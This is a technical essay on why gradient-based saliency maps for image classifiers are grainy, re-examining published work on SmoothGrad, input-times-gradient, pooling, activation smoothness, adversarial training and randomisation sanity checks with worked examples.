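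$$E\big[(\nabla f)^2\big] = 4\pi^2\int \|\omega\|^2\, S_f(\omega)\, S_{\sqrt p}(\omega)\, d\omega$$

$S_f$ is the power spectrum of the score along pixel values, and $S_{\sqrt p}$ is the power spectrum of the square root of the perturbation density. The factor $4\pi^2\|\omega\|^2$ is the square of the derivative's $2\pi\omega$. For Gaussian noise, the two factors combine into a band-pass filter proportional to

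$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

which peaks at $1/(2\sqrt2\,\pi\sigma)$, or about $0.11/\sigma$. Doubling the noise halves the frequency to which the filter responds most.

The derivation contains a mistake. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient and then averages, but the derivation equates this with the total power of a smoothed gradient, which means averaging first and then squaring. The order matters because positive and negative slopes cancel in an average unless they are squared first. As a result of the mistake, the formula without noise gives the same answer for every pixel value. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to placing the origin at the image. In the ripple example, however, the squared gradient does change with the pixel's value, from 355 at $x = 0$ to 40 at $x = 0.025$.

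A two-pixel model shows how much difference the order makes. Let its score be the slow wave $\sin(2\pi x)$ of one pixel plus the ripple $0.1\sin(40\pi x)$ of another, with both pixels at 0. The exact averages are:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Mean gradient, slow pixel | Mean gradient, ripple pixel | Mean square, slow pixel | Mean square, ripple pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 12.57 | 39.5 | 157.9 |
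| 0.01 | 6.27 | 5.71 | 39.3 | 82.3 |
| 0.05 | 5.98 | 0.00 | 35.9 | 79.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.85 | 0.00 | 20.6 | 79.0 |

Noise of 5% removes the ripple from the mean gradient, as a band-pass filter should. In the mean square, the ripple pixel's score falls by half and then stays at 79, which is higher than the slow pixel's score at every noise level. The published formula would give the ripple pixel a score near zero.

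The mean of the squared noisy gradients equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Seo and colleagues use this identity for VarGrad, a method that maps the variance of the noisy gradients. The identity explains why the ripple reappears in the variance as noise removes it from the mean.

So the band-pass account is right for SmoothGrad, with the filter given earlier, but wrong for SmoothGrad-Squared. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues observe that squared maps generally become smoother as the noise increases. This is probably because the mean square measures the typical steepness of the score around an image, which is steadier than the slope at one point.

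### Pixel rankings that reverse

If the noise level selects a frequency band, then it can also decide which pixel looks important. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove this for two pixels that contribute equally overall but at different frequencies. Let the frequencies be one and two cycles between black and white. Under their squared-gradient filter, the scores at $\sigma = 0.05$ are 0.82 for the slower pixel and 1.82 for the faster one. At $\sigma = 0.1$ they are 0.45 and 0.17, so the order has reversed. The crossing point follows from setting the two scores equal:

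$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\ln\omega_j - \ln\omega_i}{4\pi^2(\omega_j^2 - \omega_i^2)}$$

For these frequencies, $\sigma$ is about 0.077. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the reversal a Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The proof relies on the faulty formula, but the same argument works for the magnitude of the signed average, with the crossing point moved to about 0.11. With true squared averages, the reversal in the example need not happen. If both pixels sit where their curves are steepest, the faster one ranks higher at every noise level. A different reversal can happen when the faster pixel sits on a crest, where its slope is zero. It ranks last without noise but overtakes the slower pixel once $\sigma$ passes about 0.044, because the noisy copies reach the steep parts of its curve. More noise then raises the rank of the higher-frequency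 pixel, which is the opposite of the filter's predicted effect.

In either case the noise level affects the explanation, and someone choosing $\sigma$ by eye may settle on whichever map matches their expectations. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a rule for picking $\sigma$ based on the match between the filter and the model's spectrum, and a method, SpectralLens, that averages squared gradients over a range of noise levels. Only the rule depends on the formula, but users of SpectralLens still have to decide how much weight to give each noise level.

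### Does multiplying by the image amplify high frequencies?

In an appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues apply their theory to input-times-gradient in one sentence. They set the explainer to $x\nabla$, use no noise, and conclude, without deriving it, that this "causes amplification of high-frequency features of the input signal". In the same sentence, they attribute the factor $\|2\pi\omega\|^2$ to the perturbation distribution, but their main text correctly gives that distribution a flat spectrum. The factor can only come from the gradient, so the plain gradient map has it too.

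For a given image, $x$ is a fixed number. If the pixel in the ripple example has the value 0.5, multiplying by it halves the two amplitudes, from 6.28 and 12.57 to 3.14 and 6.28. The ripple's slope is still twice that of the slow wave. The same appendix treats the corresponding factor in Integrated Gradients, image minus baseline, as a constant scaling.

One could instead let $x$ vary and ask for the spectrum of the whole function $x f'(x)$. Multiplying a function by $x$ differentiates its transform with respect to $\omega$ and multiplies it by $i/2\pi$. The transform of $f'$ is $i2\pi\omega\hat f(\omega)$, so the transform of $x f'(x)$ is

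$$\frac{i}{2\pi}\frac{d}{d\omega}\big(i2\pi\omega\hat f(\omega)\big) = -\frac{d}{d\omega}\big(\omega\hat f(\omega)\big)$$

The derivative contributes one power of $\omega$, and multiplying by the pixel value $x$ adds no more. For example, if a ReLU unit switches on when the pixel reaches brightness $c$, its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and the jump produces the high frequencies. After multiplication by $x$, the jump is from 0 to $c$. When $c$ is between 0 and 1, this smaller jump makes the high frequencies weaker, and when $c$ is 0 the jump disappears.

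There is one way for the multiplication to add a power of $\omega$, and it requires noise. Smilkov and colleagues note that their averaging can be combined with any gradient-based method. If someone multiplies each noisy image by its own gradient before averaging, the result is

$$E\big[(x+\epsilon)f'(x+\epsilon)\big] = x\,E\big[f'(x+\epsilon)\big] + \sigma^2 E\big[f''(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

The last term contains a second derivative, which adds a second factor of $2\pi\omega$. At the frequency where SmoothGrad's filter peaks, the last term's amplitude is $\sigma/x$ times that of the first, which is a fifth when the noise is 10% and the pixel value is 0.5. Averaging the gradients before multiplying by the original image avoids this term. The map in the appendix uses no noise, so the term is zero there.

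The high-pass factor therefore comes from the gradient. Readers may still take "input signal" to mean the image and its fine detail. As the previous section showed, multiplying by the input can raise or lower a map's spatial frequencies, but a theorem about how the output varies with a single pixel's value cannot establish which.

### Conditions on the theory

Mehrpanah and colleagues state that any perturbation is a low-pass filter, but their proof only covers distributions that have a density, such as Gaussian noise. It uses the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, by which the Fourier transform of an integrable function fades to zero at high frequencies. The proof doesn't cover a Dirac distribution or methods that switch pixels between two fixed values, such as RISE, which scores regions by covering random parts of the image. If a pixel keeps its value half the time and takes a replacement value otherwise,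 a ripple in the output that completes a whole number of cycles between the two values passes through at full strength. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the smoothness of RISE maps to the coarseness of the masks, which is a spatial effect.

Even a perturbation with a density may not produce a band-pass filter. Integrated Gradients spreads its points evenly along a line, and for a single pixel, averaging over them weakens waves in proportion to $1/\omega$. This cancels the derivative's factor of $\omega$ but doesn't suppress high frequencies any further. Multiplying the average slope by the distance from the baseline gives the change in the score, in which the ripple again has a tenth of the slow wave's amplitude. The multiplication scales both waves equally, so it is the averaging that removes the high-pass effect.

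The theory also assumes that the network responds linearly to the perturbation distribution. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and restrict it to small neighbourhoods of the image. The restriction is unnecessary for a signed average, because an average is linear in the probabilities even when the network is nonlinear. The score must still have a Fourier transform. A ReLU network's score can grow without limit outside the normal range of pixel values, so the transform is defined only over a limited range or in a generalized form.

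A bigger complication is that SmoothGrad adds noise to every pixel at once, while the analysis treats pixels one at a time. With many pixels, the exponent contains the sum of the squared frequencies along all of them. For example, a wave might complete only a hundredth of a cycle as any one pixel value goes from its minimum to its maximum, but do so for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Changing one value would barely affect the output, yet 10% noise would reduce the wave to about 5% of its strength. SmoothGrad can therefore remove components that vary slowly with each individual pixel.

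### Two frequencies that need not agree

Two models of an eight-pixel row show that how quickly the score oscillates with a pixel's value does not determine how quickly the gradient varies across the row. The first model's score is $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - \dots - x_8$, which is linear in each pixel but has the finely alternating gradient from the previous section. The second model's score is $\sin\big(40\pi(x_1 + \dots + x_8)\big)$. It completes 20 cycles as any one pixel goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient is the same for all eight pixels, so the gradient map is flat.

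Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against confusing the two kinds of frequency and point out that small structures in a picture need not be high-frequency in their sense. They add that the two tend to go together in practice. Their evidence is a visual comparison of SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-50 at increasing noise levels, in which spatial detail appears to fade along with the high pixel-value frequencies.

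SmoothGrad never averages neighbouring pixels, so if its maps become spatially smoother, the components that cancelled must have been spatially fine. It is less clear that those components were also high-frequency along individual pixels, because the effect of the noise adds up across the whole image. The noise also hides fine texture in the photograph, which may push the network towards coarser features. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) gives the two spectra separate names and argues that their high-frequency ends are linked when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

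## Why input gradients contain so much fine detail

The amount of detail the multiplication can add depends on how rough the input gradient already is. Muzellec and colleagues measured that roughness in three classifiers trained on ImageNet. ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence.

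### Fourier signatures of saliency maps

They took the Fourier transform of each saliency map and averaged the amplitude over all directions at each spatial frequency. They then averaged over 1,000 images to get one curve per method, its Fourier signature. They summarised each curve by the slope of its best-fitting straight line, which they call the power/frequency slope, although they calculate it from amplitudes. The flatter the line, the more fine detail the maps contain.

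On ResNet50V2, saliency maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency content than maps from perturbation methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. Maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only from the network's last layers, fell in between. The results for ConvNeXt and ViT were consistent with this.

The comparison doesn't show that the fine detail in gradient maps is an artefact. The perturbation method Occlusion covers a patch of the image and gives every pixel under it the same score, and RISE also uses coarse masks. Their maps would look smooth even if the network relied on single pixels. Showing that the gradient's fine detail is an artefact requires finding where in the network it arises.

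### Pooling and striding

Convolutional networks shrink the image in stages. Max-pooling replaces each small block of values with the largest one, and average pooling replaces it with the mean. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. Backpropagation runs through these steps in reverse, so it spreads the gradient of a small array over a larger one.

Suppose a network reduces a row of eight values to four, and the gradient with respect to each of the four outputs is 1. With average pooling over pairs, both members of a pair contribute equally, so each gets ½ and the gradient stays flat. With max-pooling, only the larger member affects the output, so it gets 1 and its neighbour gets 0, which might give $[0,1,1,0,1,0,0,1]$. A one-pixel filter with a stride of 2 reads every other value, so the gradient is $[1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0]$, the one-dimensional form of a checkerboard.

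The table shows the resulting power at each frequency. The max-pooling values hold if either member of a pair is equally likely to be the larger. In the last two rows, white noise of variance 1 replaces the constant gradient.

| Incoming gradient | Step | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Average pooling | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Max-pooling | 16 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.4 | 4 |
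| Constant | Stride of 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| White noise | Average pooling | 4 | 3.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| White noise | Max-pooling | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Max-pooling adds power to a flat gradient, with more added at higher frequencies, while average pooling suppresses the finest patterns. Wider filters reduce the effect of striding but don't remove it. For example, a filter three pixels wide with equal weights and a stride of 2 alternates between covering a pixel once and covering it twice, so the gradient goes 1, 2, 1, 2.

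Muzellec and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG16, an older and simpler convolutional network. After max-pooling layers, the gradient's Fourier signature rose towards the high frequencies. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, the signature fell below that of the convolution layers.

They also tracked the slope layer by layer, from the prediction back to the image. In ResNet50 it jumped at the start of each block of layers, where the network changes the array's size, and stayed stable inside the blocks. According to the appendix, slopes from different blocks are not comparable when the arrays differ in size, so the jumps are weaker evidence than they appear. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights had nearly the same profile as the trained one, and a version with average pooling had clearly less high-frequency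 content. An untrained network has not learned to rely on fine detail, so much of the roughness must come from the architecture.

The role of max-pooling in particular is less certain. According to the appendix, the ResNet50 experiment replaced strided convolutions as well as max-pooling, so their effects can't be separated. VGG16 allows a clearer test because it shrinks the image only by max-pooling. Moving its pooling window one pixel at a time, which hardly shrinks the array, reduced the high frequencies, while increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. Taking a maximum therefore contributes most to the high frequencies when combined with downsampling. Max-pooling also can't explain the fine detail in ConvNeXt or ViT, which don't use it.

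### Does the fine detail predict anything?

If the high frequencies are an artefact, removing them should do no harm. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with a first-order Taylor approximation. They changed the image by a perturbation $\varepsilon$ and compared the new output with a prediction from a filtered gradient:

$$S(x+\varepsilon) \approx S(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla_\sigma S(x)$$

The FORGrad paper tested gradients after removing frequencies above a cut-off, which ranged from 224 (no filtering) down to 5. On ResNet50, even strong filtering left the error close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself or uniform noise gave much larger errors. On ConvNeXt and ViT, zeros and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. The paper concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can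 be treated as noise. Its method of filtering gradients, FORGrad, is based on this premise.

The conclusion depends on the perturbation's spatial pattern, which they do not specify. The predicted change, $\sum_i \varepsilon_i g_i$, can also be written as a sum over spatial frequencies, where each frequency in the gradient contributes only to the extent that the perturbation contains it too. For example, a low-pass filter reduces the gradient of the alternating model from the previous section, $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - \dots - x_8$, to zero. If every pixel brightens by the same amount, the score doesn't change, as the filtered gradient predicts. If each pixel instead receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score typically changes by 0.28, but the filtered gradient still predicts no change. Testing only smooth perturbations would therefore suggest that the high frequencies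 are noise, even though this model's gradient contains nothing else.

Independent pixel noise would avoid that problem, but it contains all frequencies equally, so each part of the gradient would count according to its power. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a cut-off of 5 keeps at most about 80 of 50,176 frequency components. For the filtered gradient to do ten times better than zeros, those components would need to hold roughly nine tenths or more of the gradient's power. That is hard to reconcile with Fourier signatures full of high frequencies.

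So the test shows that either the perturbations or the gradient contained few high frequencies. It does not show that the removed part of the gradient is wrong, and for a small enough perturbation the full gradient by definition gives the best linear prediction. A more direct test would perturb the image only at the removed frequencies and measure how large the perturbation can get before the gradient's prediction fails. If the prediction failed before the change became visible, there would be good reason to call that part of the gradient noise.

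### Fluctuating derivatives and irrelevant features

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that rapidly fluctuating derivatives cause the grain in saliency maps. This is plausible for ReLU networks, because their gradients can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that the grainy maps might be accurate, and that pixels scattered across the image might be central to the network's decision.

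Their evidence is only suggestive. They found that a single pixel's derivative fluctuates and that training on noisy images made the maps look cleaner. But in their 2025 study of ReLU networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues report that Gaussian noise during training had a negligible effect on the high-frequency tail of the gradient's spatial spectrum. Both findings may be right, because the networks differed and a map can look cleaner without a change in its spectrum. Fluctuation alone also doesn't explain grain, because it accounts for a pixel's derivative changing from one image to the next but not for neighbouring pixels having different derivatives in the same image.

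Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the maps are noisy because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU unit passes on any positive input, whether or not it matters for the class, and a pixel can have a nonzero gradient if active units connect it to the output. In their view, the small gradients of irrelevant features then grow as backpropagation multiplies them at each layer.

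One experiment tested whether saliency maps highlight useless pixels by replacing the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the same 10 by 10 patch of random values. The resulting network was about as accurate as before, but its gradient was nonzero on the patch. The researchers took this as evidence that saliency maps can be misleading. However, because the patch never varied, training did not push the network to become insensitive to it. The weights attached to a constant patch act like a bias term, so changing the patch would change the score, and the nonzero gradient correctly reflects that. A pixel can affect the output without carrying information about the class, and the gradient measures only the effect on the output.

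A second experiment used 100 images with outlines of the objects. Erasing object features inside the network reduced the margin of the object's class over the next-best class more than erasing background features did. But the filters seemed to keep both kinds of features about equally often, though Kim and colleagues judged this by eye. Their account explains why the background appears in the saliency map but not why the map is grainy, since irrelevant features could just as well produce a smooth haze. Learned relevance also can't account for the high frequencies in an untrained network's gradients.

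### Smoothing the ReLU

Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the grain to the ReLU itself, whose sharp bend adds high pixel-value frequencies to the network's output. They link these to the gradient's spatial frequencies with a proof that assumes smooth images. It represents the trained network by a kernel, a function that compares the image with each training image $t$:

$$S(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t\, k(x,t)$$

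One analysis starts from the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation for very wide networks, and replaces it with the Laplace kernel, which is similar and has a sharp peak where its two inputs are equal. It then keeps a single training image and compares it with the input image, treating one row of each as a curve. Where the two curves cross, the kernel's slope changes sign. The gradient therefore jumps at that position in the row, which it would not do with a smoother kernel, and the jump contains high spatial frequencies.

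The argument has a gap. It applies the kernel to the two pixel values at one position, but a Laplace kernel of the usual kind depends on the distance $r$ between the whole images. Its derivative at pixel $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial x_i} = k'(r)\,\frac{x_i - t_i}{r}$$

The factor $k'(r)/r$ is the same for every pixel, so the gradient map is the difference between two photographs multiplied by a constant. The map has no jump where the curves cross, and its spatial spectrum has the same shape whether the kernel is sharp or smooth. With many training images, the kernel affects the mixture, but the published proof does not analyse this. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumption excludes edges in the image.

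The experiments do not depend on the proof. They replaced ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth version whose sharpness is set by $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

SoftPlus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and a small $\beta$ should give smoother gradients. For example, if two neighbouring units have inputs of −0.1 and 0.1, their ReLU slopes are 0 and 1, so the first unit blocks the gradient and the second passes it unchanged. With SoftPlus at $\beta = 0.9$, the slopes are 0.48 and 0.52, so both units scale the gradient by almost the same amount.

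They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), on CIFAR-10, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at two resolutions. Their measure of fine detail was expected frequency, the average spatial frequency weighted by power:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the map's spatial power spectrum, scaled to a total of 1. Replacing the values in each map with their ranks before the transform kept a few extreme pixels from dominating the spectrum. With ten training runs per setting, expected frequency rose with $\beta$ on all four datasets.

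The next table gives averages over 1,000 images. The first two columns are for networks trained on Imagenette, and the last two are for pretrained ImageNet models. Only relative sizes matter, and lower means smoother.

| Map | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, $\beta=0.9$ | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
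| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| LRP | 0.394 | undefined | 0.282 | undefined |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

Smoothing the ReLU cut the plain gradient's expected frequency by 48%, more than SmoothGrad did on the ReLU network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score backwards through the network, and Kim and colleagues note that a common version is equivalent to input-times-gradient in ReLU networks. If the table's LRP row uses that version, multiplying by the image raised expected frequency by only 1% in the small network and 7% in ResNet50. Integrated Gradients, which also averages the gradient, was 2% higher than the plain gradient in the small network and 4% lower in ResNet50. These changes are small compared with the effect of smoothing the activation function, as expected if the gradient is already rough.

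Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the Imagenette networks at 60% validation accuracy so that the networks would be comparable. Without this cap, after about 200 epochs of training, the trend persisted but was less clear, and the smoother networks were less accurate. Depth had little effect on the spectrum. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, added considerable high-frequency content, and skip connections, which carry values past some layers, added a little.

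They also use the change in expected frequency to measure how far a method departs from the original model, which they call the explanation gap. This is a crude measure of faithfulness because two very different maps can have the same average frequency. For example, the gap between a map and its mirror image would be zero.

The pooling and activation results are compatible. Muzellec and colleagues changed how the network shrinks the image, Mehrpanah and colleagues changed the activation function, and both changes affected the gradient's fine detail. No experiment covered here varies both in the same network, so we don't know how much each contributes.

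### Vision transformers

Transformers fit the ReLU explanation less well. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smoother activation function. Contrary to their theory, the ReLU version had the lower expected frequency, 0.239 compared with 0.248. They suggest that transformers correspond to a different kind of kernel.

Dividing an image into patches also affects the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computed maps of how the pixels of one image influence the link between a training image and a test image. The maps from a ViT with 16 by 16 patches had a visible patchwork structure, but those from two ResNets did not. The paper attributes this structure to backpropagation reaching the pixels through a step that handles each patch separately. In a 224-pixel image, a pattern that repeats with every patch has power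 at 14 cycles per image and its multiples, up to the limit of 112. The paper also attributes limited spatial resolution to the patches, but patches do not necessarily limit it. A colour patch of that size has 768 values, and ViT-B/16 represents it with 768 numbers, so the gradient can in principle take any pattern inside the patch.

*Spec$^2$R* (2026) applied Fourier analysis to the internal patch representations of vision transformers. In DeiT-III, which is trained on labelled images, high-frequency variation grew from block to block, while the representations in DINO, which is trained without labels, increasingly followed the outlines of objects. But a 14 by 14 grid of patches can hold at most 7 cycles in each direction, so even its highest frequencies are low on the scale of pixels. These results do not show how rough the input gradient is.

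### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training shows that the weights matter as well as the architecture. It trains the network on images altered to cause as much error as possible, usually with a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to any pixel value. For a small change, the worst case is to move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which changes the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

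Training a network to resist such attacks therefore tends to reduce the sum of its absolute gradients. The gradients $[1,1,1,1]$ and $[2,0,0,0]$ have the same sum of squares, but their absolute sums are 4 and 2, so penalising the absolute sum favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the limit of many neurons, much data and vanishingly small attacks, training selects an optimal classifier that minimises a combination of the absolute sum and the network's complexity.

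In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the effect with the Gini index, which is 0 for an evenly spread map and close to 1 for a map concentrated on very few pixels. Adversarial training raised the plain gradient's index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. Integrated Gradients maps were more concentrated even with ordinary training, at 0.77 on Fashion-MNIST. The multiplication probably contributes, since it sets the map to zero over the black background of those images.

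Bhusal and colleagues also blurred the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training, which left the Gini index almost unchanged. That result doesn't show whether the gradient became spatially smoother, because the index does not depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling a map's pixels leaves its Gini index the same, and a map with a single bright pixel has an index close to the maximum of 1 even though its spectrum is flat.

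## The criticism that the map mostly shows the image

Smilkov and colleagues warned that a black-and-white border in a photograph can produce an edge in the product of input and gradient. They also gave the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If zero encodes black, the product is zero all over the ball, so the map has a ball-shaped hole regardless of what the model did. In both cases, the outline in the map comes from the photograph.

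The general criticism runs as follows:

1. The product keeps the image's structure, whatever the gradient is.
2. Viewers judge a saliency map by that structure, because a map that traces the object looks right.
3. So a convincing map need not contain any information about the model.

Most of the evidence concerns the claim about the product of input and gradient, which is easy to test by replacing the gradient with something meaningless and seeing what remains of the map.

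### Randomising a trained network

Adebayo and colleagues based their weight-randomisation experiment on the idea that a map can help someone debug a model only if it changes when the model does. They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output layer back. They did the same with two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black.

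They compared the maps before and after each stage using three measures. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares averages, variances and covariances in small windows. Histograms of gradients (HOG) record how strongly and in which directions values change within each block of the map.

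| Measure | Maps compared | Input-times-gradient after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Absolute | Similarity remains |
| Rank correlation | Signed | Near zero almost at once |
| SSIM | Signed | Similarity remains |
| HOG | Signed | Similarity remains |

For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible in the product of input and gradient after several stages of randomisation, and also when layers were randomised one at a time.

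The split is not simply between signed and absolute maps, since SSIM and HOG found similarities in signed maps too. HOG usually treats a change from light to dark like one from dark to light, so reversing every sign in a map makes no difference to it. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction stable. For values between −1 and 1, the usual constant is 0.0036. Two unrelated windows then score 0.04 on this factor if their standard deviations are 0.2, but 0.82 if they are 0.02. Product maps of the same image are both quiet wherever the image is close to zero, so they can score well there without agreeing about anything. This is probably part of the reason why SSIM stayed up while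 the signed rank correlation collapsed.

Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing product maps with arrays of Gaussian noise. Every score was within 0.003 of zero, so high scores don't arise by default. But they didn't multiply the noise by the image, so the check can't show how much similarity a shared image produces.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* measured this by computing Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without the factor of image minus baseline. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third stage of randomisation, and their SSIM was almost half as high. The signed rank correlation was close to zero either way. So the multiplication accounts for about half of the SSIM, and the rest has some other cause. With BERT, a language model the researchers had trained to classify sentences as positive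 or negative, the maps changed after randomisation even with the factor. The numbers that represent a word have no visible shape to carry over, and the researchers also summed the scores for each word, which lets positive and negative values cancel.

### Training on random labels

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test in which they shuffled the labels of the training images instead of altering the weights. They trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. The signs in its product maps differed from those of a properly trained network, but the digits remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

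In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) repeated the experiment with a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. After training it on random labels, they too could see a handwritten 3 in the product map.

On MNIST, the map is almost certain to show the digit's silhouette. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and the product of input and gradient is zero at all of them for any network. The silhouette would disappear only if the gradient were also close to zero on the strokes. Adebayo and colleagues saw similar effects on Fashion-MNIST, but its images also have black backgrounds.

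### Multiplying an image by noise

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network. For each ImageNet photograph $x$, they drew two random arrays $u$ and $v$ and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The input dominated the product, even when the random arrays changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this kind "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradient looks noisy.

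How similar the two products should be is a short calculation. Suppose that no pixel is zero and that the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian values with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Taking logarithms of the absolute scores turns the products into sums:

$$\log|x_i u_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|u_i|$$

$$\log|x_i v_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|v_i|$$

The two sums share the term $\log|x_i|$ and nothing else. Let $V$ be the variance of $\log|x_i|$ across the image. The logarithm of the absolute value of a Gaussian has a variance of $\pi^2/8$, about 1.23, so each sum has variance $V + \pi^2/8$ and their covariance is $V$. Their correlation is therefore

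$$\frac{V}{V + \pi^2/8}$$

The signed scores, by contrast, have zero correlation for any image, because the expected value of $x_i u_i \cdot x_i v_i$ is $x_i^2$ times the means of $u_i$ and $v_i$, which are both zero. The image partly determines the magnitudes in both maps but gives them no shared pattern of signs, which is enough to produce the split in the rank correlations.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of image. For the last column, the logarithms are first averaged over 3-by-3-pixel blocks, assuming that the image is uniform within each block. This averaging leaves $V$ unchanged but divides the random part of the variance by nine.

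| Image | $V$ | Single pixels | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, zero is black (log-normal values, standard deviation half the mean) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Photograph, zero is the mean brightness (Gaussian values) | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Strokes of a digit (half the pixels white, the rest spread evenly from black to white) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The claim that these maps "mostly return the input" is too strong for individual pixels. When zero represents black, only 15% of the variance in the log scores comes from the photograph. But a viewer sees small regions as well as single pixels, and averaging over a region removes much of the noise while preserving the image. This may be why researchers can still recognize a bird in maps whose pixel scores are only loosely related.

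Centring can make the copying stronger, because pixels near the mean get scores near zero. What then shows through is each pixel's distance from the mean, whether it is lighter or darker. (In the eight-pixel row from earlier, where both values are equally far from the mean, centring instead lowers the correlation from 0.20 to zero.)

A trained network's gradient is not random, however. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the products add up to the class score, so a high score requires the gradient to partly line up with the image. Gupta and Arora measured this alignment by scaling the image and the gradient to unit length and adding up their products. They got 0.1 to 0.2 for the class the network chose, while two random arrays of 10,000 values would typically give about 0.01. Multiplying by noise is therefore a good model of a randomised network, but it leaves out the part of the product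 that makes up a trained network's score.

### Edges that are already in the gradient

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output can look like a plausible explanation because it usually outlines the object. If a viewer already expects the classifier to have used the object, the outline seems to confirm that expectation.

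This comparison is stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than against input-times-gradient. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps were among the most similar to the edge detector's output, and Adebayo and colleagues found that they hardly changed when the network was randomised. When the researchers blanked out everything but the edges in a photograph, the guided backpropagation map looked much the same.

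Multiplying by the image doesn't detect edges. If the image is a white disc on black and the gradient is noise, the product is a speckled disc, while an edge detector would draw a ring. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about linear models, for which the plain gradient of a random model looks like white noise and Integrated Gradients gives a noisy version of the photograph. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients has a stray factor of ½, which changes the scale of the map but not its appearance.)

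The edges in the one-layer convolutional network's maps are already in its plain gradient, so removing the multiplication by the input would not remove them. An edge in the gradient is also not necessarily misleading, because this network's score does respond differently to small changes at an edge than to small changes in a flat region.

### One digit, ten classes

Gupta and Arora found that the image is visible in the map even without randomisation. They gave a trained digit classifier a picture of a 3 and computed a product map for each class. The 3 was clearly visible in all the maps they show, including those for the classes "5" and "7".

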